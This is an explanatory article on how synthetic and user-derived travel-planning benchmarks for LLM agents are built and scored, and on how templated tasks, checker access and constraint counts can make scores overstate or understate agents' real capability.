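# Synthetic benchmarks for LLM agents and real user requirements: how to tell whether a score overstates capability

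## How a templated benchmark is built and what its score measures

A benchmark for AI agents is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the results. An agent here is a large language model (LLM) that can call outside tools, such as a flight search, and take many steps before it delivers an answer. Developers use benchmark scores to compare agents, and other people use them to predict how well an agent will serve its users. Those predictions are least reliable when the tasks did not come from users. In many agent benchmarks, a program generates the requests, which takes little effort and makes the results easy to mark.

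Researchers have compared generated and user-written requests in most detail for travel planning, and much of that work starts from the benchmark in Xie, Zhang and colleagues' *TravelPlanner* (2024). One of its requests is for a seven-day trip for five people from Indianapolis to three cities in Colorado, leaving on March 11th, 2022, with a budget of $15,100. The travelers are bringing their pets, want entire rooms, and hope to eat Mexican, Italian, Mediterranean and Indian food.

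A constraint is a condition that a program can check on the finished plan, such as a total cost of at most $15,100 or lodging that accepts pets. To produce this request, a program filled a fixed set of slots (origin, destination, dates, party size, room rule and so on), mostly at random, and a language model turned the filled slots into sentences. A templated benchmark is a test set made this way, whereas a user-derived task set consists of requests that people wrote, either while using a product or in answer to a questionnaire.

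A mother planning the same week for a real family might write that her father cannot manage stairs, that one child gets carsick, and that they would rather not change hotels every night. TravelPlanner has no slot for any of this, so its score does not directly measure whether an agent could handle such requests.

### From slots to sentences

TravelPlanner contains 1,225 requests. Before writing them, Xie and colleagues built a closed database of nearly four million records, most of them flights from March 2022, which the agent searches with six tools. The flights are real, but their prices are the distance multiplied by a random factor between 0.2 and 0.5. The restaurants come from a Zomato dataset and the lodgings from Airbnb, but the researchers assigned both to American cities at random, then gave the restaurants random cuisines and the lodgings random room rules. Because the database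 is fixed, every agent sees the same options, which makes scores repeatable. However, the food available in each city is unrelated to the real city.

The program then drew a departure city, a destination and a range of dates at random. Trips last three, five or seven days. A three-day trip goes to one city, a five-day trip to two cities in a randomly chosen state, and a seven-day trip to three. Xie and colleagues also set three levels of difficulty. An easy request has one traveller and usually only a budget. A medium request has two to eight travellers and adds one constraint from a fixed pool. A hard request adds three constraints from the same pool plus transport.

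| Kind of constraint | Values the program can choose | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | a total in dollars | easy, medium, hard |
| Room rule | parties, smoking, children under 10, pets, visitors | medium, hard |
| Room type | entire room, private room, shared room, anything but a shared room | medium, hard |
| Cuisine | Chinese, American, Italian, Mexican, Indian, Mediterranean, French | medium, hard |
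| Transport | no flights, no self-driving | hard |

If we ignore the particular values, these rules allow only eight combinations of constraint types: the budget alone, the budget plus one of three others, or the budget plus three of four others.

GPT-4 then worded the requests. Its prompt showed three filled records, each with a matching request in English, followed by a new record to put into words. Twenty graduate students wrote a plan for each request, at about 12 minutes and $0.80 a plan, and Xie and colleagues accepted a plan only if it satisfied every constraint in their marking script. The original budgets came from rules of thumb that might have been too generous, so the team finally recalculated each one from the cost of the student's plan. This guarantees that every request has at least one solution and that the budget is fairly tight. A real traveller, however, usually sets a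 budget before knowing what the trip will cost, and may set one that no plan can meet.

The mix of requests is also a design decision. Three trip lengths and three difficulty levels give nine groups, and the validation set, on which developers tune their agents, has 20 requests in each. The test set of 1,000 has between 82 and 122 requests per group, with 348 easy, 333 medium and 319 hard overall. Groups of equal size make sense for comparing levels, but they aren't based on how many real travellers bring one constraint and how many bring four. The mix affects the overall score because pass rates differ by level. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo all the information it needed, it passed 8.0% of easy requests, 2.2% of hard ones and 4.4% overall. A larger share of easy requests would have raised that overall score.

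### What counts as a pass

The marking script checks each plan against hard constraints and commonsense constraints. The hard constraints are the ones in the table, and they appear in the request. The commonsense constraints don't appear in the request, and the same eight apply to every plan: every item must exist in the database, no key information may be missing, each day's activities must be in that day's city, the route must be reasonable, restaurants must not repeat, attractions must not repeat, means of transport must not conflict, and stays must meet each lodging's minimum number of nights. The Colorado trip therefore has 12 checks, eight commonsense and four hard.

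Xie and colleagues summarise the checks in two ways. Write $P$ for the set of plans and $C_p$ for the constraints of one class that apply to plan $p$. The micro pass rate is the share of all individual checks that succeed:

$$\text{micro} = \frac{\sum_{p \in P} \sum_{c \in C_p} \mathbb{1}[p \text{ meets } c]}{\sum_{p \in P} |C_p|}$$

The macro pass rate is the share of plans that succeed on every check of the class:

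$$\text{macro} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \mathbb{1}[p \text{ meets every } c \in C_p]$$

The final pass rate is the share of tasks on which the agent's plan meets every constraint of both classes at once. An agent that gets stuck and delivers nothing fails the task. Suppose an agent produces four plans for requests like the Colorado one:

| Plan | Commonsense rules met (of 8) | Hard constraints met (of 4) | Final pass |
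|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | yes |
| B | 8 | 3 | no |
| C | 7 | 4 | no |
| D | 7 | 3 | no |

The commonsense micro rate is 30 out of 32, or 94%, and the hard micro rate is 14 out of 16, or 88%. Both macro rates are 50%. The final pass rate is 25%.

An agent can therefore score well on one measure and badly on another, as the real results show. GPT-4-Turbo with the information supplied met 80.6% of the commonsense checks on the test set, but it met all eight checks on only 15.2% of requests (the macro rate). If the checks succeeded or failed independently, the macro rate would be about 18% (0.806 to the eighth power). A simple program that always takes the cheapest option met more of the hard constraints than GPT-4-Turbo, 52.4% against 44.3%, but passed no requests.

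The final pass rate is the strictest of these measures and the one papers usually report first, but it covers only what the script checks. The reference plan for the Colorado trip, which a student wrote and the script accepted, opens with a 2,132-kilometre drive from Indianapolis to Grand Junction that takes 19 hours and 21 minutes, followed by dinner. The party then sleeps at a Grand Junction lodging called "Lovely 1 BD on the Upper West Side", a mismatch caused by the random scattering. A party of five with pets could reasonably refuse this plan, but it passes because the script has no rule about driving hours.

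### From 0.6% to 97%, and the spread since

In February 2024, GPT-4-Turbo passed 0.6% of the benchmark's test requests when it had to gather the information itself using ReAct, a method in which the model alternates written reasoning with tool calls. The other models tested in that condition passed none. Some runs failed because the agent searched for flights on the wrong dates, got no results, and repeated the search until the run ended. These failures had little to do with handling several constraints at once.

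By April of the same year, Hao and colleagues (2024) had built a neuro-symbolic agent, described in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*. A language model translates the request into formal constraints, and a satisfiability solver then searches for a combination of flights, rooms and meals that meets them all, or shows that none exists. The agent's pass rate on the test set was 93.9% with Claude 3 Opus as translator and 90.2% with GPT-4. The GPT-4 rate rose to 97.0% when Hao and colleagues added a preliminary step in which the model rewrites the request as a record with fixed fields.

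That step in effect reverses the benchmark's generator. GPT-4 originally wrote the requests from filled records, and here it recovers the record from each request so that the solver can work from it. The team tuned the translation prompts on the training set, and the prompts include instructions for the kinds of constraint the generator uses. Such a system should do well on almost anything the generator can produce. Its score is a much weaker guide to how it would handle requests with a condition that the record has no field for.

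Hao and colleagues also tested their system on constraints that TravelPlanner doesn't include, such as non-stop flights, named airlines and particular types of attraction. With a few lines of description added to the prompt and no new worked examples, the model wrote usable steps for these constraints. This suggests the method can work beyond TravelPlanner, but a person had to know about the new constraints in advance and write those lines.

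*Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, January 2025) describes a method that solved 999 of the 1,000 test requests without a solver. The method keeps a population of candidate plans. A checking program scores each plan and describes in words which rules it breaks, and the language model then combines and repairs the better ones. A standard run generates up to 800 candidates. The agent receives the relevant travel information at the start. On the validation set, Gemini 1.5 Flash passed 5.6% of requests in a single attempt and 95.6% with this search. The larger Gemini 1.5 Pro then solved the rest.

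The same model's score thus varied by 90 points, and much of the difference came from access to the checker. Flash reached 55.6% with up to 800 independent attempts when the checker was used only to recognise a success. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because the request never mentions the commonsense rules, so an agent has to learn them from the checker's feedback. They also rightly point out that being able to check a plan does not mean being able to produce one. But real travellers do not supply a program that lists everything wrong with a draft itinerary, and anyone writing one would first have to know what the traveller wants.

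In *ATLAS*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2025) pointed out these assumptions: some earlier methods take the travel information as given, and others search for it but know all the constraints in advance. Their own agent had to discover both. With Gemini-2.5-Pro, a far stronger model than GPT-4, it passed 44.4% of requests, compared with 23.3% for the best alternative. Both results came well over a year after the 97% score.

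The results from 2026 are just as scattered. In March, *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) reported 52.65% on the test set with an eight-billion-parameter model and described that result as the state of the art. In May, *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) reported that Gemini-3.1-flash-lite passed 7.2% in a plain ReAct loop and 61.7% in a framework that breaks the task into checkable steps and shows the model only options that already satisfy the constraints. In November, *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) still reported low starting scores, with a refinement step raising the final pass rate from 25% to 35% in one test and from 20% to 45% in another. Most of these experiments use small or older models, so they are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

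Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, generated over 10,000 new requests using TravelPlanner's procedure. On a sample of 200, success rates closely matched those on the official validation set. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model first on successful examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results, here measured by the benchmark's own pass rates. The model's pass rate on the test requests rose from 0.1% before any training to 62.8% afterwards, while Kimi-K2.5, a leading general model, stayed below 15%.

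Few people would conclude that the small model is the better travel agent in general. Wu and colleagues also tested their models on seven sets of factual questions, with mixed results. The untrained model averaged 18.1% on these, and it averaged 41.9% after the first stage of training, so some of what it learned from travel requests helped on other tasks. Later gains on the template did not always carry over. The reinforcement learning run with the highest travel score lowered the question average to 36.7%, while a run with a different reward scored slightly lower on travel, at 58.9%, and reached 42.9% on the questions.

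A templated benchmark can start out very hard and later overstate capability, even if its requests never change. Its list of constraints is short and public, so developers can write it into a prompt, let the agent consult it through a checker, or train on more samples generated from it. This isn't cheating, and it may produce useful software, but the score then reflects the developers' knowledge of the list as well as the agent's ability. Only the ability is sure to carry over when a user types something new. A 90% score from an agent that had neither the list nor the checker would be a better forecast of performance on new requests than a 97% score from an agent that had both.

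TravelPlanner alone cannot show how large the overstatement is for real users. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a first indication. Its agent divides every trip into transport, lodging, meals and attractions, and it passed 91.67% of TravelPlanner's validation requests when it used tools and 94.44% when the information was supplied. On ChinaTravel, a benchmark that includes requests written by people, the same agent passed 85% of the easy requests and 69% of the human-written ones. These groups differ in difficulty as well as authorship, so the drop alone does not show that human authorship caused it.

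## Collecting real requirements and making them checkable

Whether the lower score on ChinaTravel's human-written requests is evidence about real users depends on how people came to write those requests. To build a task set from user requests, developers must pick a source, decide which requests to keep, turn each one into conditions that a program or a grader can apply, and check the result. Each decision can change how hard the tasks are.

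### Who writes the requests, and why

Product logs contain requests from people who wanted the answer, so the wording, the omissions and the proportions of easy and hard requests come from real use. But a log covers only one product, and people ask a product for things they expect it to do. Someone planning a honeymoon may never open a map app, so the app's log would not include their requests. Logs also contain private information, so outside researchers can rarely read them.

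The alternative is to elicit requests by asking people to write them. A questionnaire is quick, the writers can consent to publication, and the researcher can ask for every detail the test needs. However, the writers may have no trip in mind, and the form influences what they ask for. Crowdsourcing through a paid survey platform reaches people beyond one campus, but it also encourages them to write whatever gets accepted fastest.

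Some teams base test prompts on real use without having to include customers' messages. For *TRUEBench*, Park, Song and colleagues (2025) studied how people used an in-house productivity assistant at Samsung, then had more than 40 in-house annotators write prompts of the kind that come up in practice. Six reviewers revised these until nobody objected, which left 1,329 prompts. The team asked for complex prompts, which probably makes the tasks harder than everyday ones, and the reviewers edited for clarity, which removes the muddled wording that real users produce.

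### ChinaTravel's writers and annotators

*ChinaTravel* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected its human-written requests in two rounds. In the first, from August to October 2024, student volunteers (121 undergraduates, 86 master's students and 43 doctoral students) wrote over 250 requests and received 1 yuan each for a minute or two of work. The 154 requests that passed quality control became the validation set. In the second, from November 2024 to April 2025, the survey platform WJX collected requests for a test set of 1,000, at 6 yuan for each valid one. This period included the Spring Festival, winter breaks and spring outings, so the test set isn't tied to one season.

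Payments to the writers of both sets come to only about 6,250 yuan. Annotation was the bigger obstacle to a larger set, because an annotator had to know both the benchmark's constraint language and its sandbox, a closed database of trains, flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions in ten Chinese cities. The work had four stages:

1. GPT-4o drafted the code for each request.
2. Five annotators divided up the requests and corrected the drafts.
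3. Three of the benchmark's main developers reviewed all the code, corrected it, and excluded invalid requests that they could not verify in the sandbox.
4. The same three developers checked everything again.

Drafting with GPT-4o saves time, but a person correcting a plausible draft may overlook a condition it left out. Such drafting could also favour agents that read requests the way GPT-4o does, although GPT-4o itself scored below DeepSeek-V3 on both human-written sets. Expert review of every request should catch most coding errors, but it is less likely to catch a misreading the experts share, since the same three people did both final checks and Shao and colleagues report no agreement rate between independent annotators. The questionnaire was also anonymous, so no one could easily ask the writer what a request meant.

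### Translating one request into code

ChinaTravel expresses constraints in a domain-specific language, a small programming language built for one purpose. It looks like Python and has 35 built-in functions that read facts from a finished plan, such as an activity's type, cost or start time. Annotators combine these functions with arithmetic, comparisons, loops and the logical operators "and", "or" and "not". The marking program then runs the code on the agent's plan and returns yes or no.

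One of the human-written requests is for two classmates who want four days in Nanjing. Their budget is 1,500 yuan, excluding transport and accommodation, "just for activities and meals". Shao and colleagues print the request without its code, but a translation in the style of their examples would be:

```
spent = 0
for act in allactivities(plan):
    typ = activity_type(act)
    if typ in ["attraction", "breakfast", "lunch", "dinner"]:
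        spent = spent + activity_cost(act)
return spent <= 1500
```

Line by line, the program:

- starts a running total at zero;
- goes through every activity in the plan, from the outbound train to the journey home;
- looks up what type of activity each one is;
- continues only if the activity is an attraction or a meal, which leaves out trains, flights and hotels;
- adds the activity's cost to the total;
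- returns "true" if the total is at most 1,500 yuan, and "false" otherwise.

TravelPlanner's menu has a slot for the total budget but none for part of it, so its generator could never produce this request. The menu also has no slot for requiring that the travellers reach Shanghai before 6 p.m. on the second day. In ChinaTravel's language, an annotator can write a loop that finds the train or flight arriving in Shanghai that day and checks that it arrives before 6 p.m. The plan already contains the costs and times needed to check both requirements, but TravelPlanner has no rules for those checks.

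The two benchmarks also handle words like "not" and "or" differently. TravelPlanner offers "no flights" and "anything but a shared room" only as preset values in a slot, so its designers would have to add a new value for every other exclusion. In ChinaTravel's language, "not" can go in front of any check and "or" can join any two, so one piece of code can accept a plan that includes either of two museums.

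The language still depends on what the database records. Shao and colleagues explain that to support a request for scenic routes, a developer would add a scenic rating to the database and then a function that reads it. The imagined family request in the previous section included a father who cannot manage stairs. The database would need a field for step-free access, because no combination of existing conditions with "and", "or" and "not" could express this requirement.

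Some wishes have no natural pass mark, such as one group's wish to spend as little as possible on a trip to Shenzhen. ChinaTravel can express such a preference as a quantity to minimise, such as total cost, and rank plans by it. It handles these preferences separately from the pass-or-fail constraints, so a plan can pass even if a much cheaper one exists.

### What the code leaves to judgement

The Nanjing program gives an exact answer, but the annotator had to settle two questions before writing it. The database lists prices per person, but a plan multiplies the price of each meal or attraction by the number of tickets, so the program treats 1,500 yuan as a joint budget. If the students meant 1,500 each, the limit should be 3,000. The Chinese wording also excludes "tickets", meaning train or bus tickets, so it is unclear whether metro rides within Nanjing count towards the budget. One more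 line of code would include them. An agent could reasonably interpret either point differently from the annotator and fail as a result.

Vague requests lose more of their meaning when they are turned into checkable rules. Another pair of travellers wanted to see some of Wuhan's historic areas and eat the local specialities that residents often eat. The published code requires at least one attraction of the type "historic site" and at least one meal at a restaurant whose cuisine is "Hubei". A three-day plan with one Hubei lunch meets the food requirement, even if only tourists eat at that restaurant. For a family whose children cannot eat spicy food, Shao and colleagues expect the agent to avoid Sichuan and Chongqing restaurants. That rule would accept a Hunan restaurant that serves very spicy food and reject a Sichuan restaurant with plenty of mild dishes.

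### How authentic the requests are

Shao and colleagues call their requests authentic, and *VeriTrip* (2026), a later travel benchmark, repeats the description. The requests are authentic in the sense that people wrote them in their own words, but researchers did not observe anyone planning a trip.

The questionnaire first asked participants to choose a departure city and a destination from a list of ten, and then the number of travellers and days, each from one to five. The instructions named the constraints the agent could handle, including budgets for particular activities. Participants also saw a sample request with the agent's full answer, and sample requests at three levels of difficulty. The hardest sample had the travellers leave from Beijing Railway Station before 10 p.m. on the second day. Participants wrote their own request after seeing these instructions and samples.

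This matters for one of the benchmark's main findings, that the human-written requests contain kinds of constraint that the synthetic ones lack. Shao and colleagues give departure times and dining costs as examples, but the questionnaire had already shown participants a departure deadline and suggested budgets for specific activities. Some participants would surely have thought of these anyway, but we can't tell from the data how many.

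The form also changed requests in smaller ways. One family of three asked for a week in Chengdu, but the entry records a five-day trip, probably because five days was the maximum.

Several features of the collection could make the tasks easier or harder than real use:

| Feature | Could make tasks easier | Could make tasks harder |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions list the supported constraints | Writers stay within what the sandbox can handle | Writers add conditions they would not have thought of |
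| Samples show three difficulty levels | Writers copy clear, complete wording | Writers try to match the hardest sample |
| The form asks for cities, party size and days | The basics are never missing | The fixed numbers may contradict the text |
| Developers exclude requests they cannot verify | Needs outside the database disappear | No obvious effect |
| Annotators fix one reading of vague wording | A token gesture can pass | A sensible plan based on another reading fails |

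It is also unclear whether every human-written request has a solution. Shao and colleagues say that a search found at least one valid plan for each synthetic request, but for the human-written ones they say only that developers excluded those they could not verify in the sandbox. If verifying a request meant finding a valid plan, the exclusions removed some of the most constrained requests and made the set easier. If it only meant checking that the code ran and the places existed, some of the remaining requests may be impossible, and even a perfect agent would fail them.

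The exclusions probably matter most. At least 96 of the first 250 or so requests did not make it into the validation set, and Shao and colleagues do not say how many were nonsense and how many were reasonable requests that the sandbox could not handle. If many were reasonable, the set provides little evidence about the requests that would be least familiar to an agent. The effect of the samples is harder to guess, but researchers could easily measure it by giving half the participants the same form without samples or a list of constraints and comparing what the two groups write.

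ChinaTravel's human-written sets show the variety of conditions people can express better than a fixed menu does, but they are a weaker guide to how often people mention each condition without being prompted. It would therefore be a mistake to treat scores on these sets as a cautious lower estimate of how agents do with real users.

### Requests from a map service

TravelBench, published at the ACL conference in July 2026, starts from requests logged by Amap, Alibaba's map and navigation service. In *Beyond Itinerary Planning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) used logs from August to November 2025. After initial filtering and removing duplicates, they had about 5,000 requests. Their table of earlier benchmarks also lists ChinaTravel as having real queries, but the wording in the two sets is very different. One Amap user rambles about being desperately sleepy and wanting to charge somewhere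 nearby and have a nap. Cheng and colleagues gave the agent the original wording, stumbles included.

The range of tasks also differs. TravelPlanner and ChinaTravel test only whole-trip planning, which is just one subcategory here. Many Amap users wanted to find a place, plan a route or compare options. This is good evidence of what people ask a map service, but it doesn't show that people planning holidays have simpler needs than ChinaTravel suggests, since they may take their more complex requests elsewhere.

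Cheng and colleagues then sorted the requests into three subsets, with language models doing most of the sorting:

- **Unsolvable (100 requests).** GPT-5.1 and two Qwen models judged whether an agent with the benchmark's ten tools could carry out each request. A request entered this subset only if all three said no, because a tool was missing, essential context was missing or the user wanted nothing that an agent could act on. The researchers then removed ambiguous cases by hand.
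- **Single-turn (500 requests).** GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash-preview each attempted every solvable request three times. If at least four of the six attempts finished without a question to the user, the request counted as single-turn.
- **Multi-turn (500 requests).** Here all six attempts included a question to the user. In the test, a language model plays the user and answers from a profile that the agent cannot see.

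The unsolvable subset includes requests of a kind that ChinaTravel discards. Real users do ask for things a system cannot do, and a good agent should tell them when it can't help. But whether a request is unsolvable depends on which tools the agent has. Setting a reminder counts as unsolvable only because the benchmark has no tool for reminders.

The sorting also probably removed some difficult but feasible requests, because a request could not enter the solvable subsets if even one of the three models judged it unsolvable. It excluded borderline cases, where an agent has to decide whether to ask, because requests on which one, two or three of the six attempts finished without a question fit neither definition. Both exclusions should make the test easier. Human annotators agreed with the labels on 95 to 97 of the 100 requests they checked in each subset, so the labels are mostly right for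 the requests that remain, but this check did not cover the requests that the sorting removed.

To choose requests for TravelBench, Cheng and colleagues ranked them with an algorithm that repeatedly picks the one least similar to those already picked. This covers unusual requests well and avoids filling the test with near-copies of "find a car park", but it also gives rare requests more weight than a random sample would. The broad categories kept roughly their original proportions. Within a category, though, how often a particular request appears in TravelBench is a poor estimate of how common it is among Amap users.

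### How a model grades the answers

No one wrote constraint code for TravelBench's requests. For the solvable ones, Gemini-3-Flash-preview reads the agent's whole run and gives ratings from 1 to 5 for planning, for accurate use of the information it found, and for presentation. Multi-turn runs get a fourth rating for how well the agent questioned the user. A second pass by the same model, called the meta-judge, can lower a score that looks too generous. Finally, the score falls in proportion to the share of invalid tool calls. If $\bar{r}$ is the mean rating, $m$ the meta-judge's rating from 1 to 5, and $e$ the number of invalid calls out of $n$, the score for one task is:

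$$S = \frac{\bar{r} - 1}{4} \times \frac{m}{5} \times \left(1 - \frac{e}{n}\right)$$

Suppose a run gets ratings of 5, 4 and 4, the meta-judge leaves the score unchanged ($m = 5$), and one of ten tool calls is invalid. The mean rating of 4.33 is rescaled to 0.83, and the invalid call reduces this to 0.75. GPT-5.1 averaged 73.8 out of 100 on the single-turn subset. This is an average of partial scores, not the percentage of answers that met the user's needs, so it isn't comparable with a final pass rate. In one multi-turn run, the agent planned a drive from Foshan to Dali and assumed the user wanted to leave that day instead of asking. It lost marks on planning and on questioning the user, but still got partial credit.

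To test the grader, Cheng and colleagues had three people rate 100 multi-turn runs by GPT-5.1. The grader's ratings differed from theirs by 0.52 points on average, while each person differed from the median of the three by 0.48. That is close agreement for a subjective task, but all 100 runs came from one strong agent, so the result may not hold for agents that fail in other ways. Grading the same runs again changed the overall scores by only about 0.01 points, so the grader is consistent, though not necessarily correct. Cheng and colleagues also warn that scores are only comparable if the same model does the grading.

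The unsolvable subset has an exact check, which an agent passes if its first response contains a fixed tag meaning that it cannot do the task. But the subset contains no solvable requests, so an agent that always gave up would score 100%. Llama3.2-3B passed 90% of these requests but scored only about 4 out of 100 on the multi-turn subset and about 6 on the single-turn subset. Cheng and colleagues interpret the 90% pass rate as caution about requests the model cannot carry out, but it could just as well reflect a habit of giving up. Mixing solvable requests into the same test, with the same instructions, would distinguish these explanations.

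### Natural requests or exact checks

ChinaTravel and TravelBench make opposite trade-offs between reliable checking and the range of requests they can include. ChinaTravel's code identifies exactly which constraint a plan broke, and anyone can rerun it and get the same answer. But every request has to fit the benchmark's formal language and database, which affects both what participants wrote and what the developers kept. TravelBench can include the sleepy driver, whose wish for somewhere to nap would be hard to express in code, but its grader may miss a broken budget that a six-line program would catch every time.

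TRUEBench uses a strict pass-or-fail rule but can include conditions that no database records. Park and colleagues wrote each prompt's checklist of constraints after the prompt itself, so the checklist did not limit what the writers could ask for. They added unstated expectations, such as that a translation should not change the meaning, partly by studying how models had responded. Another model checked each list for errors, omissions and unnecessary items, and people fixed the problems it found. A language model then judges whether a response meets each item, and the response passes only if it meets them all. The pass rate therefore still depends on a model's judgement.

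A travel benchmark could check prices and times with code and leave the other requirements to a grader. It would need to report the two results separately, because an error in the code repeats identically on every run, while a grader's errors may change from one model to the next. Annotating requests this way takes far more work than collecting them, but it also lets researchers count the constraints in each one. With only TravelBench's logs, they would have to decide what counts as a constraint before comparing its requests with TravelPlanner's.

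## Comparing how many constraints each request carries

A plan gets a final pass only if it meets every constraint in the request, so the score depends on how many constraints each request contains. The same agent can get very different scores on two benchmarks just because the requests in one contain more constraints.

### A simple model of the score

Suppose an agent meets each constraint with probability $p$, and that success on one constraint tells us nothing about success on another. The agent then passes a request with $k$ constraints with probability $p^k$. If a share $w_k$ of the requests have $k$ constraints, the expected score is:

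$$S = \sum_k w_k\, p^k$$

With $p = 0.9$, the agent passes 90% of requests with one constraint, 59% of those with five and 39% of those with nine. On a benchmark with equal numbers of requests at each count from one to five, its score is:

$$S = \frac{0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 + 0.590}{5} \approx 0.74$$

Now suppose that users' requests have six to twelve constraints, with binomial weights centred on nine. Of every 64 requests, one has six constraints, six have seven, 15 have eight, 20 have nine, 15 have ten, six have eleven and one has twelve. The agent passes about 39% of these requests, so the benchmark score of 74% is nearly twice its success rate with users.

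The size of the overstatement depends on how good the agent is:

| Chance of meeting each constraint | Score with 1–5 constraints, equal shares | Score with 6–12 constraints, bell shape |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 91% |
| 95% | 86% | 63% |
| 90% | 74% | 39% |
| 70% | 39% | 4% |

For a very reliable agent, a mismatch in counts makes little difference. For the others it can matter more than the choice of model.

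Matching the average count is not enough, because the spread also affects the score. The curve $p^k$ is convex, meaning that it falls steeply at first and then flattens. If we cut a request from nine constraints to one, the agent's chance of passing rises by 51 points. If we raise it from nine to 17, the chance falls by only 22 points. A benchmark with equal shares at every count from one to 17 therefore gives a score of 44%, compared with 39% if every request has nine constraints, although the mean is nine in both cases. For a mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, a good approximation is:

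$$S \approx p^{\mu}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln p)^2 \sigma^2\right)$$

The number of constraints per request has a variance of 24 in the wide benchmark and 1.5 in the bell-shaped one, so the bell-shaped benchmark gives almost the same score as one where every request has nine constraints.

A benchmark can also understate how well an agent serves users. If half of users' requests have one constraint, 30% have two, 15% have three and 5% have four, the same agent would pass 84% of them. On a benchmark spread evenly from one to twelve constraints, it would score only 54%. This could easily happen in practice, since developers often want hard tasks that separate the best agents, while many users make simple requests, such as finding a car park.

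### Published counts and what they include

Shao and colleagues compared the constraint counts of three travel benchmarks. ChinaTravel's requests have roughly six to twelve constraints each, and the counts are approximately bell-shaped in distribution. TravelPlanner's requests have at most five. Requests in Trip Planning, an earlier benchmark in which a model plans a route between cities from flight information, have up to 16 constraints, but of only two kinds.

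These figures look a lot like the worked example above, but they are only comparable if a constraint means the same thing in each benchmark. ChinaTravel's formal records also have entries for the number of days, people and tickets. Three of its synthetic requests show how much this adds:

| Request | Entries in the record | Entries other than days, people and tickets |
|---|---|---|
| One person, two days in Shanghai, local food | 4 | 1 |
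| Three people, two days in Beijing, by air, three double rooms | 6 | 3 |
| Three people, three days in Suzhou, by train, Japanese food, 7,300 yuan, two twin rooms | 8 | 5 |

The number of tickets repeats the number of people, as Shao and colleagues instructed the model that wrote the requests. An agent will rarely get either number wrong, so counting them as two more chances to fail makes little sense.

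ChinaTravel's published range of six to twelve constraints per request probably includes entries like these. The Wuhan request described earlier asks for two things, historic areas and local food, so it falls within that range only if at least four other entries also count as constraints. Subtracting three entries from every request lowers the range to three to nine and raises the model's score for the 90% agent from 39% to 54%.

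The number of constraints in each TravelPlanner request is also uncertain. Under Xie and colleagues' rules, nearly equal shares of requests have one, two and four hard constraints, so the agent that meets each constraint 90% of the time would score 79%. Bui and colleagues give higher counts for the validation set: two or three constraints in 40% of requests, four in 38%, and five or more in 22%. With those counts, the same agent would score about 67% to 70%. The requests are the same, so the difference of around ten points comes only from how the constraints are counted.

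Anyone comparing two sets of requests should therefore count constraints the same way in both. A sensible rule is to count each condition once if the user states it and a plausible plan could break it. Checks that apply to every request, such as TravelPlanner's eight commonsense rules or ChinaTravel's 25 rules about prices, opening hours and so on, belong in a separate factor. If an agent passes all of these checks with probability $q$ whatever the user asks for, they multiply its score by $q$ however many constraints the request carries.

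By this rule, the human-written ChinaTravel requests probably still have more constraints than TravelPlanner's, at around three to nine each compared with one to four. The difference is smaller than in the published ranges, and part of it may come from the questionnaire, which showed people what they could ask for.

A benchmark with more constraints per request isn't always harder, either. In a comparison by Shao and colleagues, GPT-4 passed 31.1% of Trip Planning's tasks, while GPT-4-Turbo passed only 4.4% of TravelPlanner's, even with all the information supplied. Sixteen constraints of two familiar kinds can be easier to satisfy than four that involve prices, rooms and restaurants. In terms of the model, the two benchmarks have different values of $p$.

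### When a plan fails everything at once

The model assumes that failures are independent, but ChinaTravel's results contradict this. Shao and colleagues' neuro-symbolic agent, with DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, met 38.7% of the individual constraints in the 1,000 human-written test requests. If failures were independent, it would have met every constraint in 15% of requests with two constraints and in fewer than 1% of those with six. It met every constraint in 23.3% of requests.

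The main reason is that the agent delivered a plan for only 44.6% of requests. Its search stops after five minutes, and a request without a plan fails all its constraints at once. Assuming undelivered plans earned no credit, the delivered plans met about 87% of their constraints, and about 52% of these plans met all of them. If each constraint were met independently with probability $p = 0.87$, that result would correspond to between four and five constraints per request, which is plausible here.

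So a better model includes the share of requests, $d$, for which the agent delivers anything:

$$S = d \sum_k w_k\, p^k$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a delivered plan meets a given constraint. Using the raw 38.7% in the original formula instead would make the prediction far too low. The share $d$ may also fall as the number of constraints rises, because a more constrained search takes longer, so $d$ is worth measuring at each count.

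### When each constraint becomes harder to meet

Another assumption is that $p$ stays the same as constraints accumulate. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Instructions Multiply* with 216 writing tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan. They gave each task between one and ten instructions that a program could check, such as including a keyword or avoiding commas. The task stayed the same while the number of instructions changed, and the instructions were always compatible with one another, so the effect of the count is much easier to isolate than in a travel benchmark, where harder requests often differ in other ways too.

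They measured how often each model followed each instruction on its own, then multiplied those rates to predict how often it would follow several at once. The predictions were off by an average of 21 percentage points with five instructions and 34 points with ten. When they instead used rates measured on requests with the same number of instructions, the average errors fell to 4 and 2 points. Multiplication therefore works well if the per-instruction rate $p$ comes from requests with the right number of instructions.

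For a single instruction, $p$ can change sharply. In a similar test with programming tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 20% of the time when there were five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 97% to 2%. The share of programs that passed their functional tests barely changed, so the models could still write working code.

Harada and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts success from the number of instructions alone. When they fitted it to requests with up to five instructions, its predictions for ten were off by 15 points on average. When they used requests with up to nine, the error was 3 points. A benchmark that stops at five constraints is therefore a weak basis for predicting how an agent will handle ten, even with a sensible formula.

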